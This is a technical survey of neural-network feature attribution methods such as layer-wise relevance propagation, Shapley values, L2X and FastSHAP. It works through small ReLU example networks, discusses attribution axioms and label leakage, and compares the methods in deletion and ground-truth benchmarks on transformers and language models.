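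EVAL-X can miss such cases. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations of film reviews built to encode a model's prediction. One method chose the words most strongly associated with the predicted label, without examining how the model processed the review. With ten words, these explanations gave EVAL-X an accuracy of 83.7 per cent, too high for the test to flag them as encoding. A word like "terrible" suggests a negative review even if it describes the writer's day, so choosing it because the model's prediction was negative reveals that prediction through a word that really appears in the review.

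Attribution scores can also leak the label, because they may depend on it as well as on the inputs. If a method ranks the words in a review by how much they support "negative", its top ten will tend to look negative regardless of the rest of the review. *Don't be fooled* (2023) examines label leakage in methods that assign scores to inputs, and evaluates them by turning each ranking into subsets of the inputs.

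Puli and colleagues therefore developed STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is 20 times the information that the choice of inputs provides about the label beyond what their values provide. A classifier estimates this information by predicting which inputs the selector chose, with and without access to the label. In the test with animal pictures, EVAL-X gave the leaking selection −0.41 and a selection that always showed the same patch −0.61 (higher is better). STRIPE-X reversed the order, giving the leaking selection −0.87 and the fixed one −0.61.

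Puli and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty ranks any given encoding selection below any given non-encoding one. The required penalty depends on the pair, so a factor of 20 isn't guaranteed to work for every selection, and errors in the estimated information can also change the order. A large enough penalty also ranks a selection that always shows an irrelevant patch above one that shows the right animal but omits the colour. That ranking suits someone checking for hidden influences, but someone who wants to see what the animal looked like would prefer the second selection.

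## Why do the methods disagree on the same input?

The example network f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) outputs 2 at the input (2, 1). LRP's basic rule gives 0 to x₁ and 2 to x₂, the rule with α = 1, β = 0 gives 1 to each, and the Shapley values for a zero baseline are 0.5 and 1.5. All three calculations are correct. The basic rule's scores happen to match what each input adds to the output when x₁ is introduced first, and the α = 1, β = 0 scores match what each adds when x₂ is introduced first. The Shapley values average each input's contributions over the two orders.

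Explanations of larger models differ just as much. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a way of removing inputs and similar choices. Shapley values, LRP and L2X share few of these choices because they measure different things.

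| | Shapley values | LRP | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | average effect of adding the input | share of the score that flows back to the input | how well the kept inputs predict the output across the data |
| Access to the model | outputs only | weights and activations | outputs only, for many examples |
| Cost per explanation | often thousands of runs | about one gradient computation | one pass through the selector, after training |
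| Sign | yes | yes, though some rules suppress negative contributions | no |
| Scores add up to | output minus the output with no inputs | output, apart from what biases and ε absorb | no meaningful total |
| Absent input | a baseline or random draws, chosen by the user | no removal, but an implicit comparison with zero | average over examples that share the kept values |
| Dependence on data | only if the removal rule uses data | only through the trained weights | through the whole objective |

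### Two networks for one function

LRP is the only one of the three whose result can depend on how a network computes its output. Take a second network,

g(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

For non-negative inputs, f and g are the same function. Both equal 2x₂ if x₁ ≥ x₂, and x₁ + x₂ otherwise. At (2, 1), the first hidden neuron of g has the value 1, which the output layer doubles, and the second neuron outputs 0. The first neuron therefore receives the whole relevance of 2 and passes it to its only input, x₂.

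| Method | Scores for f | Scores for g |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| LRP, basic rule | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| LRP, ε = 0.1 | 0.12 and 1.88 | 0 and 1.82 |
| LRP, γ = 1 | 0.67 and 1.33 | 0 and 2 |
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 2 |

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced the principle of implementation invariance, which requires equal attributions for any two networks that produce equal outputs for all inputs. The outputs of f and g differ for some negative inputs, so the principle doesn't strictly apply to them. Passing each input through a ReLU first makes their outputs equal everywhere. Of the scores in the table, this changes only those for the ε rule, and only slightly.

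The paper's own example compares the networks ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), which both output 1 at (3, 1). If the basic rule leaves biases out of its denominators, the first network gets scores of 1.5 and −0.5 and the second gets 2 and −1. If the denominators include the biases, both networks get 3 and −1, because the rule then equals gradient × input and gradients depend only on the function. The scores in that example therefore differ because of how the rule treats biases, whereas f and g have no biases. Sarpong and Commey count LRP as implementation-invariant for standard rules in networks without biases. The comparison of f and g shows that this is true of the basic rule but not of the γ rule or the rule with α = 1, β = 0.

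*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* traces the failure to the chain rule, which holds for gradients but generally not for the finite differences LRP uses instead. The formula it gives to show this has only one intermediate quantity, whose difference cancels, so the two sides are actually equal. The problem arises when a neuron combines several inputs, because a finite difference can then be divided among them in more than one way.

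The paper argues that dependence on the implementation is a fault, because training can arrive at either set of weights depending on its random starting point, and explanations shouldn't change for that reason. This is convincing for a loan applicant, who doesn't care which of two equivalent networks the bank runs, but less so for an engineer who wants to know how one particular network works, because f and g compute their outputs differently.

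Yet LRP doesn't describe g well for the engineer either. All four rules assign x₁ zero relevance, although setting x₁ to zero would activate the second neuron and halve the output. An inactive neuron has no relevance to pass on, so LRP can't assign relevance to an input for keeping a neuron off.

### Which axioms LRP keeps

The table compares two LRP rules with Shapley values in ReLU networks without biases, where a zero input gives a zero output. The entries for the basic rule apply except where some neuron's sum is exactly zero.

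| Axiom | Shapley values, zero baseline | Basic rule | α = 1, β = 0 in the hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | yes | yes | yes |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | no |
| Dummy | yes | yes | no |
| Linearity | yes | yes | yes, if the output layer uses the basic rule |
| Continuity | yes | no | yes |
| Implementation invariance | yes | yes | no |

*Efficiency* follows from conservation only because the output for a zero input is zero. Suppose instead that a model computes x₁ + 1, so it outputs 3 at x₁ = 2. Removing x₁ lowers the output by 2, but a rule that leaves the bias out of the denominator gives x₁ a relevance of 3.

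For the *dummy* axiom, consider the network

ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

For non-negative inputs, the network always outputs x₂, so x₁ should get no relevance. At (2, 1), its hidden neurons have the values 2, 1 and 0. Under the rule with α = 1, β = 0, the first neuron passes a relevance of 2 to x₁. The second passes its relevance of −1 to x₁ too, because only x₁ contributes positively to it. This gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, the reverse of the correct scores, which the basic rule produces.

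A similar network breaks *symmetry*. For non-negative inputs,

3·ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁)

equals x₁ + x₂. At (1, 1) the two inputs have the same value and the same effect, but the rule gives 2 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Training is unlikely to produce anything this contrived. The cause is ordinary, however: two neurons partly cancel each other, and the rule ignores the negative contribution through which one of them does so.

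*Linearity* depends on the rule used in the output layer. The network f is the difference between two neurons, which the α = 1, β = 0 rule gives scores of (2, 1) and (1, 0). If the output layer uses the basic rule, the scores for f are (1, 1), which equal the difference between the neurons' scores. If the output layer also uses α = 1, β = 0, the scores are 4/3 and 2/3, which do not. *Continuity* holds for the α = 1, β = 0 rule but not for the basic rule, whose scores jump when a neuron switches on or off. Sarpong and Commey credit LRP with both properties unconditionally, but each holds only for some rules.

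Ancona and colleagues state that Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy the first five axioms. This is true of methods that use only the outputs for masked inputs, but gradient-based methods also use the function's behavior between those points, so they can satisfy the axioms with different attributions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example of min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, which is the smaller input all along the straight path from the baseline, while the Shapley values are 0.5 each. Both methods satisfy efficiency, symmetry, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance, and the paper calls a preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective. However, integrated gradients breaks continuity here, because all the credit moves to x₂ as soon as x₂ becomes the smaller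 input. The paper also mentions methods that average over several paths, some of which avoid this jump.

### Is LRP an additive method?

Lundberg and Lee placed LRP, together with LIME, DeepLIFT and Shapley values, in a class they call additive feature attribution methods. Each method in the class has an explanation model of the form

φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ

where zᵢ is 1 if input i is present and 0 if it is absent. They argue that LRP is DeepLIFT with the reference activation of every neuron fixed at zero, so that an absent input in LRP is one set to zero.

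Any list of scores can supply the φᵢ, so the form is a weak requirement. A stronger test is whether the sum predicts the output when some inputs are absent. For f, the basic rule's scores predict 2 when only x₂ is present, but the output is 1. The scores from α = 1, β = 0 predict 1 when only x₁ is present, but the output is 0. The Shapley values are off by 0.5 in both cases, but they are the best fit in Kernel SHAP's regression. LRP never evaluates the network with inputs missing, so it does not fit its scores to those outputs.

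The link to DeepLIFT also has conditions. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* proves that the ε rule matches DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and its activation functions output zero for an input of zero. With biases, hidden neurons can be active even when every input is zero, and DeepLIFT measures changes from those activations. The table shows the scores at (2, 1).

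| Neuron | DeepLIFT | Basic rule, bias in the denominator | Basic rule, bias left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 4/3 and 2/3 | 2 and 1 | 4/3 and 2/3 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 8/3 and 4/3 |

Neither convention matches DeepLIFT in both rows. Shrikumar and colleagues, who developed DeepLIFT, attribute its better results in their experiments to biases often being nonzero in practice. Even without biases, the equivalence doesn't extend to the γ or αβ rules.

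Lundberg and Lee wanted a common class so that they could prove a theorem about it. They show that once the meaning of an absent input is fixed, only Shapley values satisfy three properties. *Local accuracy* is another name for efficiency, and *missingness* requires absent inputs to score zero. *Consistency* requires that an input's score not fall when the model changes so that the input's contribution rises or stays the same in every combination. If two models have the same outputs for every combination, consistency applies in both directions, so each input must have the same score in both models.

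The scores of f and g under α = 1, β = 0 therefore violate consistency. The basic rule also violates it, though showing this requires two different functions. For non-negative inputs, one is f, which can be written as x₂ + min(x₁, x₂), and the other is x₂ + min(x₁/2, 2x₂). At (2, 1), both output 0 with no inputs or only x₁, 1 with only x₂, and 2 with both. But near (2, 1), the first function depends only on x₂, while the second equals x₂ + x₁/2. The basic rule therefore gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 0 and 2 for the first function, and 1 and 1 for the second.

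### Shapley values neuron by neuron

A backward pass can use Shapley values as its propagation rule. The equal split that AttnLRP applies to products is a Shapley value for a single multiplication. Lundberg and Lee proposed a more general method, Deep SHAP, which computes Shapley values for the inputs to each small component of a network and divides each value by the difference between that input and its expected value. The backward pass then uses the results, called multipliers, in place of the usual slopes.

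This gives the exact answer for f. With a zero baseline, the Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ are 2 and 1 for the first hidden neuron and 1.5 and −0.5 for the second. The output is the first neuron minus the second, so by linearity the attributions are 0.5 and 1.5. It also works for g. The second neuron of g is off at (2, 1), but x₂ alone would switch it on and x₁ prevents this. The multipliers preserve this effect, which LRP loses, because the neuron's Shapley values are −0.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂.

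The layer-by-layer method fails when another nonlinear layer follows. Suppose the output is ReLU(f − 1), which is 1 at (2, 1) and 0 if either input is missing. The exact Shapley values are 0.5 each. The method first divides the output of 1 between the two hidden neurons, giving them 1.5 and −0.5, and then passes these amounts down, ending with 0.25 for x₁ and 0.75 for x₂. The first step evaluates the output neuron with hidden values of (3, 0) and (0, 1), but removing inputs can only produce (0, 0), (2, 2), (1, 0) or (3, 1). The method treats the hidden neurons as if they could be present or absent independently, although both depend on the same inputs. Ancona and colleagues state the general problem, which is that the chain rule does not hold for Shapley values.

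Deep approximate Shapley propagation (DASP) estimates Shapley values with forward passes through a modified network. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution to random sets of other inputs, where every set size from 0 to N − 1 counts equally. For each size k, DASP estimates two numbers: the expected output when input i joins a random set of k others, and the expected output when it does not. The modified network estimates them by passing a mean and a variance through each neuron instead of a single value. Doing this for every input and every size takes about 2N² passes, far fewer than the 2^N needed for an exact computation. The result is approximate because separate means and variances don't capture how neurons vary together.

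Li and Cui (2019), in *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks*, took the opposite route and arrived back at LRP. They approximated the Shapley values of a single ReLU neuron by a formula in which every input has the same factor, which cancels when the values become fractions. The remaining rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ/n) / zⱼ × Rⱼ

for neurons with n inputs each. This is the basic rule with the bias shared equally, as Bach and colleagues had suggested for linear classifiers. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (2, 1), it gives 1.5 and 0.5, which are the exact Shapley values. The reason is that the ReLU changes the neuron's result only when both inputs are absent, from −1 to 0, and a change in that one case affects both inputs equally.

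For deep networks, Li and Cui call the rule only a crude approximation because it treats activations as independent. For example, if two neurons in successive layers can never be active together, no relevance should pass through both, but the formula allows it. Inactive neurons are also a problem. In one of Li and Cui's examples, a neuron has weights of 1, 2 and 3, inputs of −1, 2 and −1, and a bias of −1. The neuron is off, but its Shapley values are −1/6, 4/3 and −7/6, because the second input alone would switch it on. These values sum to zero, so a rule that divides up the neuron's relevance has nothing to distribute.

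Approximations that use backpropagation have also been applied beyond the usual image and text models. Bödeker, Kusters and Müller (2025), in *On the interpretability of neural network decoders*, applied approximate Shapley values to a recurrent network that corrects errors in a quantum computer. The network reads a series of measurements and predicts whether the stored information has flipped. From the attributions, they found that the network learned simple strategies first and only later learned to combine measurements as needed to tolerate a faulty component. They also found harmful behavior, which they traced to overfitting.

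### L2X's choice depends on the data

Unlike the other two methods, L2X makes a choice for one input that depends on the other examples. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The table lists the outputs of f.

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x₁ = 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| x₁ = 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

An L2X selector with k = 1 has to choose one input for (2, 1), where f is 2. If we treat each possible output as a class, two of three examples with x₂ = 1 have an output of 2, compared with one of three examples with x₁ = 2. Encoding the output therefore takes log₂(3/2) = 0.58 bits given x₂ and log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits given x₁, so the ideal selector keeps x₂.

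Now suppose the network and the input being explained are the same as before, but in the data x₂ is always 1 and x₁ is either 0 or 2 with equal probability. The output is then 1 or 2, depending on x₁. Because x₂ provides no information about the output, the selector keeps x₁, to which LRP's basic rule gives zero relevance.

Shapley values also depend on the data if absent inputs take random values from other examples. The next table compares the methods at (2, 1) on both data sets.

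| Method | All nine inputs equally likely | x₂ always 1, x₁ either 0 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Shapley values of f, zero baseline | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Shapley values of f, random draws | 0.39 and 0.06 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Shapley values of the probability that f = 2, random draws | 0.17 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 |
| L2X, k = 1 | keeps x₂ | keeps x₁ |

On the first data set, Shapley values with random draws favor x₁ while L2X keeps x₂. Both methods use the same examples in the same way, but Shapley values of f summarise them by the average output, and L2X by the probability of the correct output. If x₁ is 2, the possible outputs are 0, 2 and 4. Their average is 2, so x₁ alone gives the right value on average, but a guess of 2 is right only a third of the time. When the Shapley values explain the probability that f = 2 instead of f itself, they favor x₂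 too.

On the second data set, x₂ has the same value in every example, so leaving it out makes sense if the aim is to explain why this output was 2 and not 1. But L2X's answer would mislead someone planning to use the network on new data where x₂ might vary, because it doesn't show that the network still depends on x₂. Setting x₂ to 0 would bring the output down to 0.

### Training an explainer for other scores

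L2X trains a network to produce explanations in a single pass, and it judges explanations by mutual information. These two ideas are independent, and *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) uses only the first. It trains an explainer network to output a Shapley value for every input and class.

They could have computed Shapley values for thousands of examples and trained the network to reproduce them, but this would have been very expensive. Instead, they used the regression behind Kernel SHAP as the training objective. In each step, the program

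1. draws an example x, a class and a random subset S, choosing subset sizes in proportion to Kernel SHAP's weights,
2. runs the explainer to get a score φᵢ for each input,
3. adds the same amount to every score so that they sum to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the outputs with all inputs and with none, and
4. adjusts the explainer to reduce [v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ]², where the sum runs over the inputs in S.

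Suppose the explainer outputs 0.2 and 1.4 for f at (2, 1). These scores sum to 0.4 less than the required 2, so the third step adds 0.2 to each. The results, 0.4 and 1.6, are closer to the Shapley values of 0.5 and 1.5, and Jethani and colleagues proved that this correction never makes the estimates worse. The two possible subsets have outputs of 0 and 1, so the corrected scores give squared errors of 0.16 and 0.36, which average 0.26. Among scores that sum to 2, only 0.5 and 1.5 reach the minimum average of 0.25. Each training step uses only one or a few subsets, but the resulting errors average out over many steps. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best explainer outputs exact Shapley values.

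FastSHAP normally computes v(S) with a surrogate, a separate network trained to predict the model's outputs from randomly masked inputs, much like REAL-X's predictor. FastSHAP therefore approximates the conditional form of removal.

Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP's accuracy on data sets with 12 to 96 inputs, using Kernel SHAP run to convergence as the reference. On the census, news and bankruptcy data, ordinary Kernel SHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations per example to match the accuracy of one FastSHAP pass. On bank marketing data, FastSHAP was also accurate with a fixed baseline and with random draws, so the training method doesn't depend on the removal rule. These tests measure how close the scores come to the Shapley values of a chosen v. If v comes from a surrogate, they don't detect errors in the surrogate.

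Researchers have since applied FastSHAP to models that take a lot of compute to run. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses it to divide the predictions of vision-language models among their inputs. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) trains an explainer for neural operators, which take a whole function as input, such as the temperature at every point of a metal plate. Such an input has no fixed number of parts, so the attribution assigns a share to every region, and the share of two separate regions together is the sum of their individual shares. The explainer trains on ordinary Shapley values computed on grids of several resolutions. An extra input channel marks the position whose predicted value the explainer should explain.

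A trained explainer can be wrong about individual examples even if it is accurate on average. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) shows a restaurant review that a language model classified as negative. A compute-intensive reference explanation highlighted "not amazing". The trained explainer instead highlighted "Better than", from a sentence that praises the pizza.

They try to detect such failures in two ways. The first trains several explainers from different random starting points and measures how much their scores vary. The second trains another network to predict the explainer's error. Neither is foolproof, because several explainers can make the same mistake, and the error estimates come from noisy Shapley values instead of exact ones. The user decides what share of examples should keep the fast explanation. For the rest, the program computes a sampled estimate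 and blends it with the explainer's scores:

λ × trained explanation + (1 − λ) × sampled explanation

Blending the explainer's output with a sampled estimate can give a lower error than either alone. Suppose the explainer's mean squared error is 0.3 and the sampled estimate's is 0.1, with sampling errors that are random and average zero. If the explainer's weight is λ = 0.25, the blend's expected mean squared error is 0.25² × 0.3 + 0.75² × 0.1 = 0.075. For the restaurant review, the selective method reduced the error from 0.31 to 0.07.

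The trained explainers in these experiments learned from noisy examples. For tabular data, Monteiro Paes and colleagues used stochastic amortisation, which trains a network to reproduce rough Shapley estimates. They computed the estimates for each example from only 12 random orders of its inputs. A squared-error objective makes the network predict the average estimate for similar inputs, so random errors tend to cancel. For language models, they used a simpler explainer that scores each token with a linear function of the model's internal vector for that token.

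AIM, the method from *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation*, keeps the information objective, but its selector mainly generates useful masks for learning the additive weights, whereas L2X uses the selected inputs as the explanation. The mutual information term steers the selector toward masks that preserve the original prediction, while random sampling ensures that some masks produce other predictions. AIM trains all the networks together and adds a penalty that pushes the weights of unimportant inputs toward zero.

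AIM therefore resembles Kernel SHAP in fitting additive scores to masked outputs, but it uses masks that it has learned to favor for each example, which affects the scores. For f, an additive fit that uses only the full input and the mask that keeps x₂ gives scores of 1 and 1, while one that uses only the full input and the mask that keeps x₁ gives 0 and 2. Weighting both masks equally, as Kernel SHAP does, gives the Shapley values. AIM's weights can still explain a model well near a given example, but they lack the guarantees of the Shapley axioms. AIM also trains its selector and predictor jointly, which makes leakage possible. The weights are partly protected because they are fitted to reproduce the outputs of the original model, which can't learn a code hidden in the masks.

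## How do the methods perform in tests and on real models?

If two methods attribute the same prediction differently, the attributions alone can't show which is more faithful. To find out, researchers mostly either delete inputs in the order of their scores and record how the output changes, or compare the scores with a known answer. The randomisation test is at best a yes-or-no check, and EVAL-X evaluates selections instead of scores.

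### Deleting inputs in order of score

The deletion test replaces the highest-scoring input feature with a baseline value, then the next highest, and so on, running the model after each step. If the scores are faithful, the output should fall quickly. The test then starts again from the lowest score, and the output should stay high for as long as possible. The result is the area between the two output curves, so a random ranking scores about zero. Both orders produce inputs unlike the training data, but subtracting one curve from the other cancels part of the resulting distortion.

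For the earlier example network, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1) with zero as the baseline, Shapley values rank x₂ above x₁. Deleting x₂ first lowers the output from 2 to 0, where it stays when x₁ is deleted. Deleting x₁ first lowers the output from 2 to 1, and deleting x₂ then lowers it to 0. The area between the two curves is 1. LRP's basic rule gives x₁ no credit, while Shapley values give it a quarter of the total, but both methods rank the inputs in the same order and so get the same result. The test uses only the order of the scores, so it can't show which division is better.

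Methods that define importance by removal have an advantage in deletion tests, especially if they use the same baseline as the test. This is clearest for occlusion, whose highest-scoring input is by definition the one whose deletion lowers the output most. Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, which the test never makes. The corresponding test for L2X is post-hoc accuracy, measured after deleting everything outside the selection at once.

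### Comparing with a known answer

A ground-truth test needs examples in which the important inputs are known. They may be known from the formula that generated the labels, a box drawn around an object, or the passage that contains the answer to a question. The test measures how much of the attribution falls on those inputs.

All these answers describe the task rather than the model, which is what an attribution should describe. If a network recognizes horses by a photographer's copyright tag, a heatmap that highlights the tag is faithful but fails the test. Ground-truth tests therefore favor attributions that agree with human expectations. Tests on artificial data also suit methods like L2X, which measure what the data reveal about the output, because the formula that generates the labels is a property of the data. Researchers can reduce the problem by using only examples that the model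 gets right, but the model may still rely on irrelevant cues like the copyright tag.

### An impossibility theorem

Users may not learn what they want to know even from a score that does well on both tests. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that any method satisfying efficiency and linearity, such as SHAP or integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing on questions about a model's behavior, for example whether a slightly larger input would raise the output. The result requires a rich enough class of possible models, a condition neural networks easily meet.

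One input is enough to see the problem. Compare these two networks at x = 2:

ReLU(x)  and  3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1)

Both networks output 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 2, so efficiency with a zero baseline requires a score of 2 in both cases. But at x = 2, increasing x raises the first network's output and lowers the second's, which peaks at x = 1.

Whether LRP has the same problem depends on how it treats biases. In the second network, the hidden neurons have values of 2 and 1 and receive relevances of 6 and −4. If the basic rule leaves the bias out of its denominator, x gets 6 − 4 = 2, the same score as in the first network. If the denominator includes the bias, the second neuron passes on twice its relevance, and x gets 6 − 8 = −2. This score equals gradient × input, so it has the right sign for small changes. But it violates efficiency, and it would mislead someone who wanted to know the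 effect of removing x, since setting x to zero lowers the output from 2 to 0.

So the theorem doesn't cover every version of LRP. Biases and AttnLRP's softmax rule break efficiency, and using the rule with α = 1, β = 0 in the output layer breaks linearity. But a method outside the theorem can still be uninformative. Using the same rule in the hidden layer, for example, gives both networks a score of 2. For this question, increasing x a little and running the model again is better than any attribution.

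### AttnLRP against methods that remove inputs

Achtibat and colleagues ran the deletion test on a vision transformer and on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Llama 2 either classified film reviews or predicted the next word of Wikipedia articles. Each result is the area between the two deletion curves, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia |
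|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| AtMan | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 |
| Kernel SHAP | 4.71 | not tested | not tested |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| LRP, constant attention weights | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| The same with the γ rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
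| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AtMan also works by removal, but it suppresses a token in the attention weights instead of deleting it from the input. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace where information came from. The version in the table also weights these matrices by gradients.

AttnLRP beat both removal methods, although the test should favor them. Sampling error may partly explain Kernel SHAP's lower score. Achtibat and colleagues left Kernel SHAP out of the language tests because it requires so much computation. On images, most of LRP's advantage came from the γ rule, which raised the score of the constant-weight method from 2.53 to 6.06. Also sending relevance through the softmax added only 0.13. This result is for a tuned method, since γ needs careful adjustment on vision transformers.

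The AttnLRP paper also reports a ground-truth test on questions whose answers appear in an accompanying text. With Mixtral 8x7b, the token that AttnLRP scored highest was part of the answer in 96 per cent of cases, compared with 86 per cent for AtMan and 50 per cent for LRP with constant attention weights. With Flan-T5-XL, AttnLRP and gradient-weighted rollout both reached 94 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for LRP with constant attention weights and 88 per cent for AtMan.

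AtMan did well at finding answers but worse than random at ranking the words of film reviews. On another measure for Mixtral, the overlap between all positively scored tokens and the answer, AtMan beat AttnLRP by 0.83 to 0.72. The question-answering and review tests used different models, but the difference in tasks probably matters more. A model can answer a question by copying a few words from the text, so a method does well if it finds those words, whereas the evidence in a review is spread over many words.

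### Which word determines the verb?

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* tested the methods on subject-verb agreement in about 29,000 natural sentences. In "The keys to the cabinet are", for example, the plural verb depends on "keys" and not on the nearer noun "cabinet". A parser marked the subject of each verb, which served as the ground truth. The test used only sentences where the model scored the correct verb form higher than the incorrect one, and the methods explained the difference between the two scores.

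The table gives the percentage of sentences in which at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | not tested | 87 | 89 | 69 | 61 |
| LRP, constant attention weights | 69 | 56 | 74 | 82 | 69 | 75 |
| AttnLRP | 78 | 64 | 71 | 78 | 88 | 89 |
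| Size of the gradient | 78 | 56 | 59 | 58 | 28 | 28 |
| Gradient × input | 29 | 21 | 26 | 32 | 37 | 38 |
| Random scores | 8 | 8 | 28 | 28 | 24 | 24 |

ALTI-Logit divides the output among the layers that added to it, then traces the attention layers' shares back to the tokens, but not the fully connected layers' shares. It also treats attention weights as constants. It performed best on GPT-2, where AttnLRP came third, but AttnLRP had a large lead on Llama. On BERT base, the gradient's magnitude alone did as well as AttnLRP.

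No method performed best on all three model families, so we can't safely choose a method for one family based on results from another. Within each family, however, results were mostly similar for larger and smaller models. Gradient × input did little better than random scores on GPT-2, which fits its poor deletion results on Llama 2.

The choice of measure also affected the results. One measure was based on the assumption that tokens of the subject have positive scores and all other tokens have zero or negative scores. Random scores got about 50 per cent on it, and both LRP methods got less. This reflects a flaw in the assumption more than a flaw in LRP, because other words in a sentence can also support the correct verb form.

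An error in the ground truth can distort the results even more. An earlier benchmark marked the first subject in each sentence as the correct answer, but that subject sometimes belonged to a different verb. Correcting this raised ALTI-Logit's score on the small GPT-2 from about 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 means that a subject token always ranked first.

### A new method that turns out to be close to LRP

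*Dual Path Attribution* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method also known as Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP). It takes the vector that the model multiplies by its final state to score a word, and sends it backward through the network with the activations held fixed. A token's attribution is the product of the resulting vector and the token's embedding. Wherever the model multiplies two quantities, adjustable weights determine how much each path contributes.

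By default, LTP sends half of the attribution in an attention head through the value and a quarter each through the query and the key. It splits attribution equally between the two factors of a gated unit. It treats the normalisation factors as constants and takes its softmax rule from AttnLRP. AttnLRP splits products in the same proportions, so with these defaults the two methods have the same formulas, apart from AttnLRP's small stabilising constant.

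Jantsch and colleagues provide new evidence about rules that LRP uses, but their results don't show that LTP beats LRP because their baselines did not include LRP or AttnLRP. They deleted or kept the highest-scoring tokens and measured the probability of the correct next word. The total in the table, for Llama 3.1 8B, is the area under the curve for keeping tokens minus the area for deleting them.

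| Method | Factual statements | Questions about a text | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

DePass splits each token's vector into contributions and carries them forward through the network. Mean attention averages the attention weights from the last token. Mean attention nearly matched LTP on questions about a text, which again suggests that finding words to copy is easy for an attribution method. LTP's lead was much larger on film reviews, although mean attention beat it there with Llama 2 (31.85 to 26.32). DePass also beat LTP on factual statements with Qwen3 4B (20.50 to 15.83).

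The most useful test of LRP varied how relevance is divided between the value and the query and key. Giving it all to the value, which treats attention weights as constants, produced a total of 28.37 on film reviews, compared with 38.26 for the default. (The main comparison gives 30.17 for the default, so the two experiments presumably differed in their setup.) Giving it all to the query and key produced only 6.78. An equal split was close to the best setting, which supports AttnLRP's product rule on this model, although the rule's derivation from a zero baseline didn't guarantee that it would work best.

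### When a deletion test chooses the rules

Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, applied LRP to models trained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells. Cell2Sentence, which adapts ordinary language models, reads each cell as a list of gene names sorted by activity, while scGPT reads the genes together with their measured values. A linear classifier then predicted cell type from the model's final layer.

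They used a deletion test to decide which attribution method to apply. The table shows the area between the curves.

| Method | Cell2Sentence, Pythia 410M | Cell2Sentence, Gemma 2 2B | scGPT, blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, constant attention weights | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| AttnLRP | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient × input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
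| Attention rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |
| Random scores | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

They then used the same test to pick the combination of LRP rules for each model, choosing constant attention weights for Gemma and AttnLRP for the other two.

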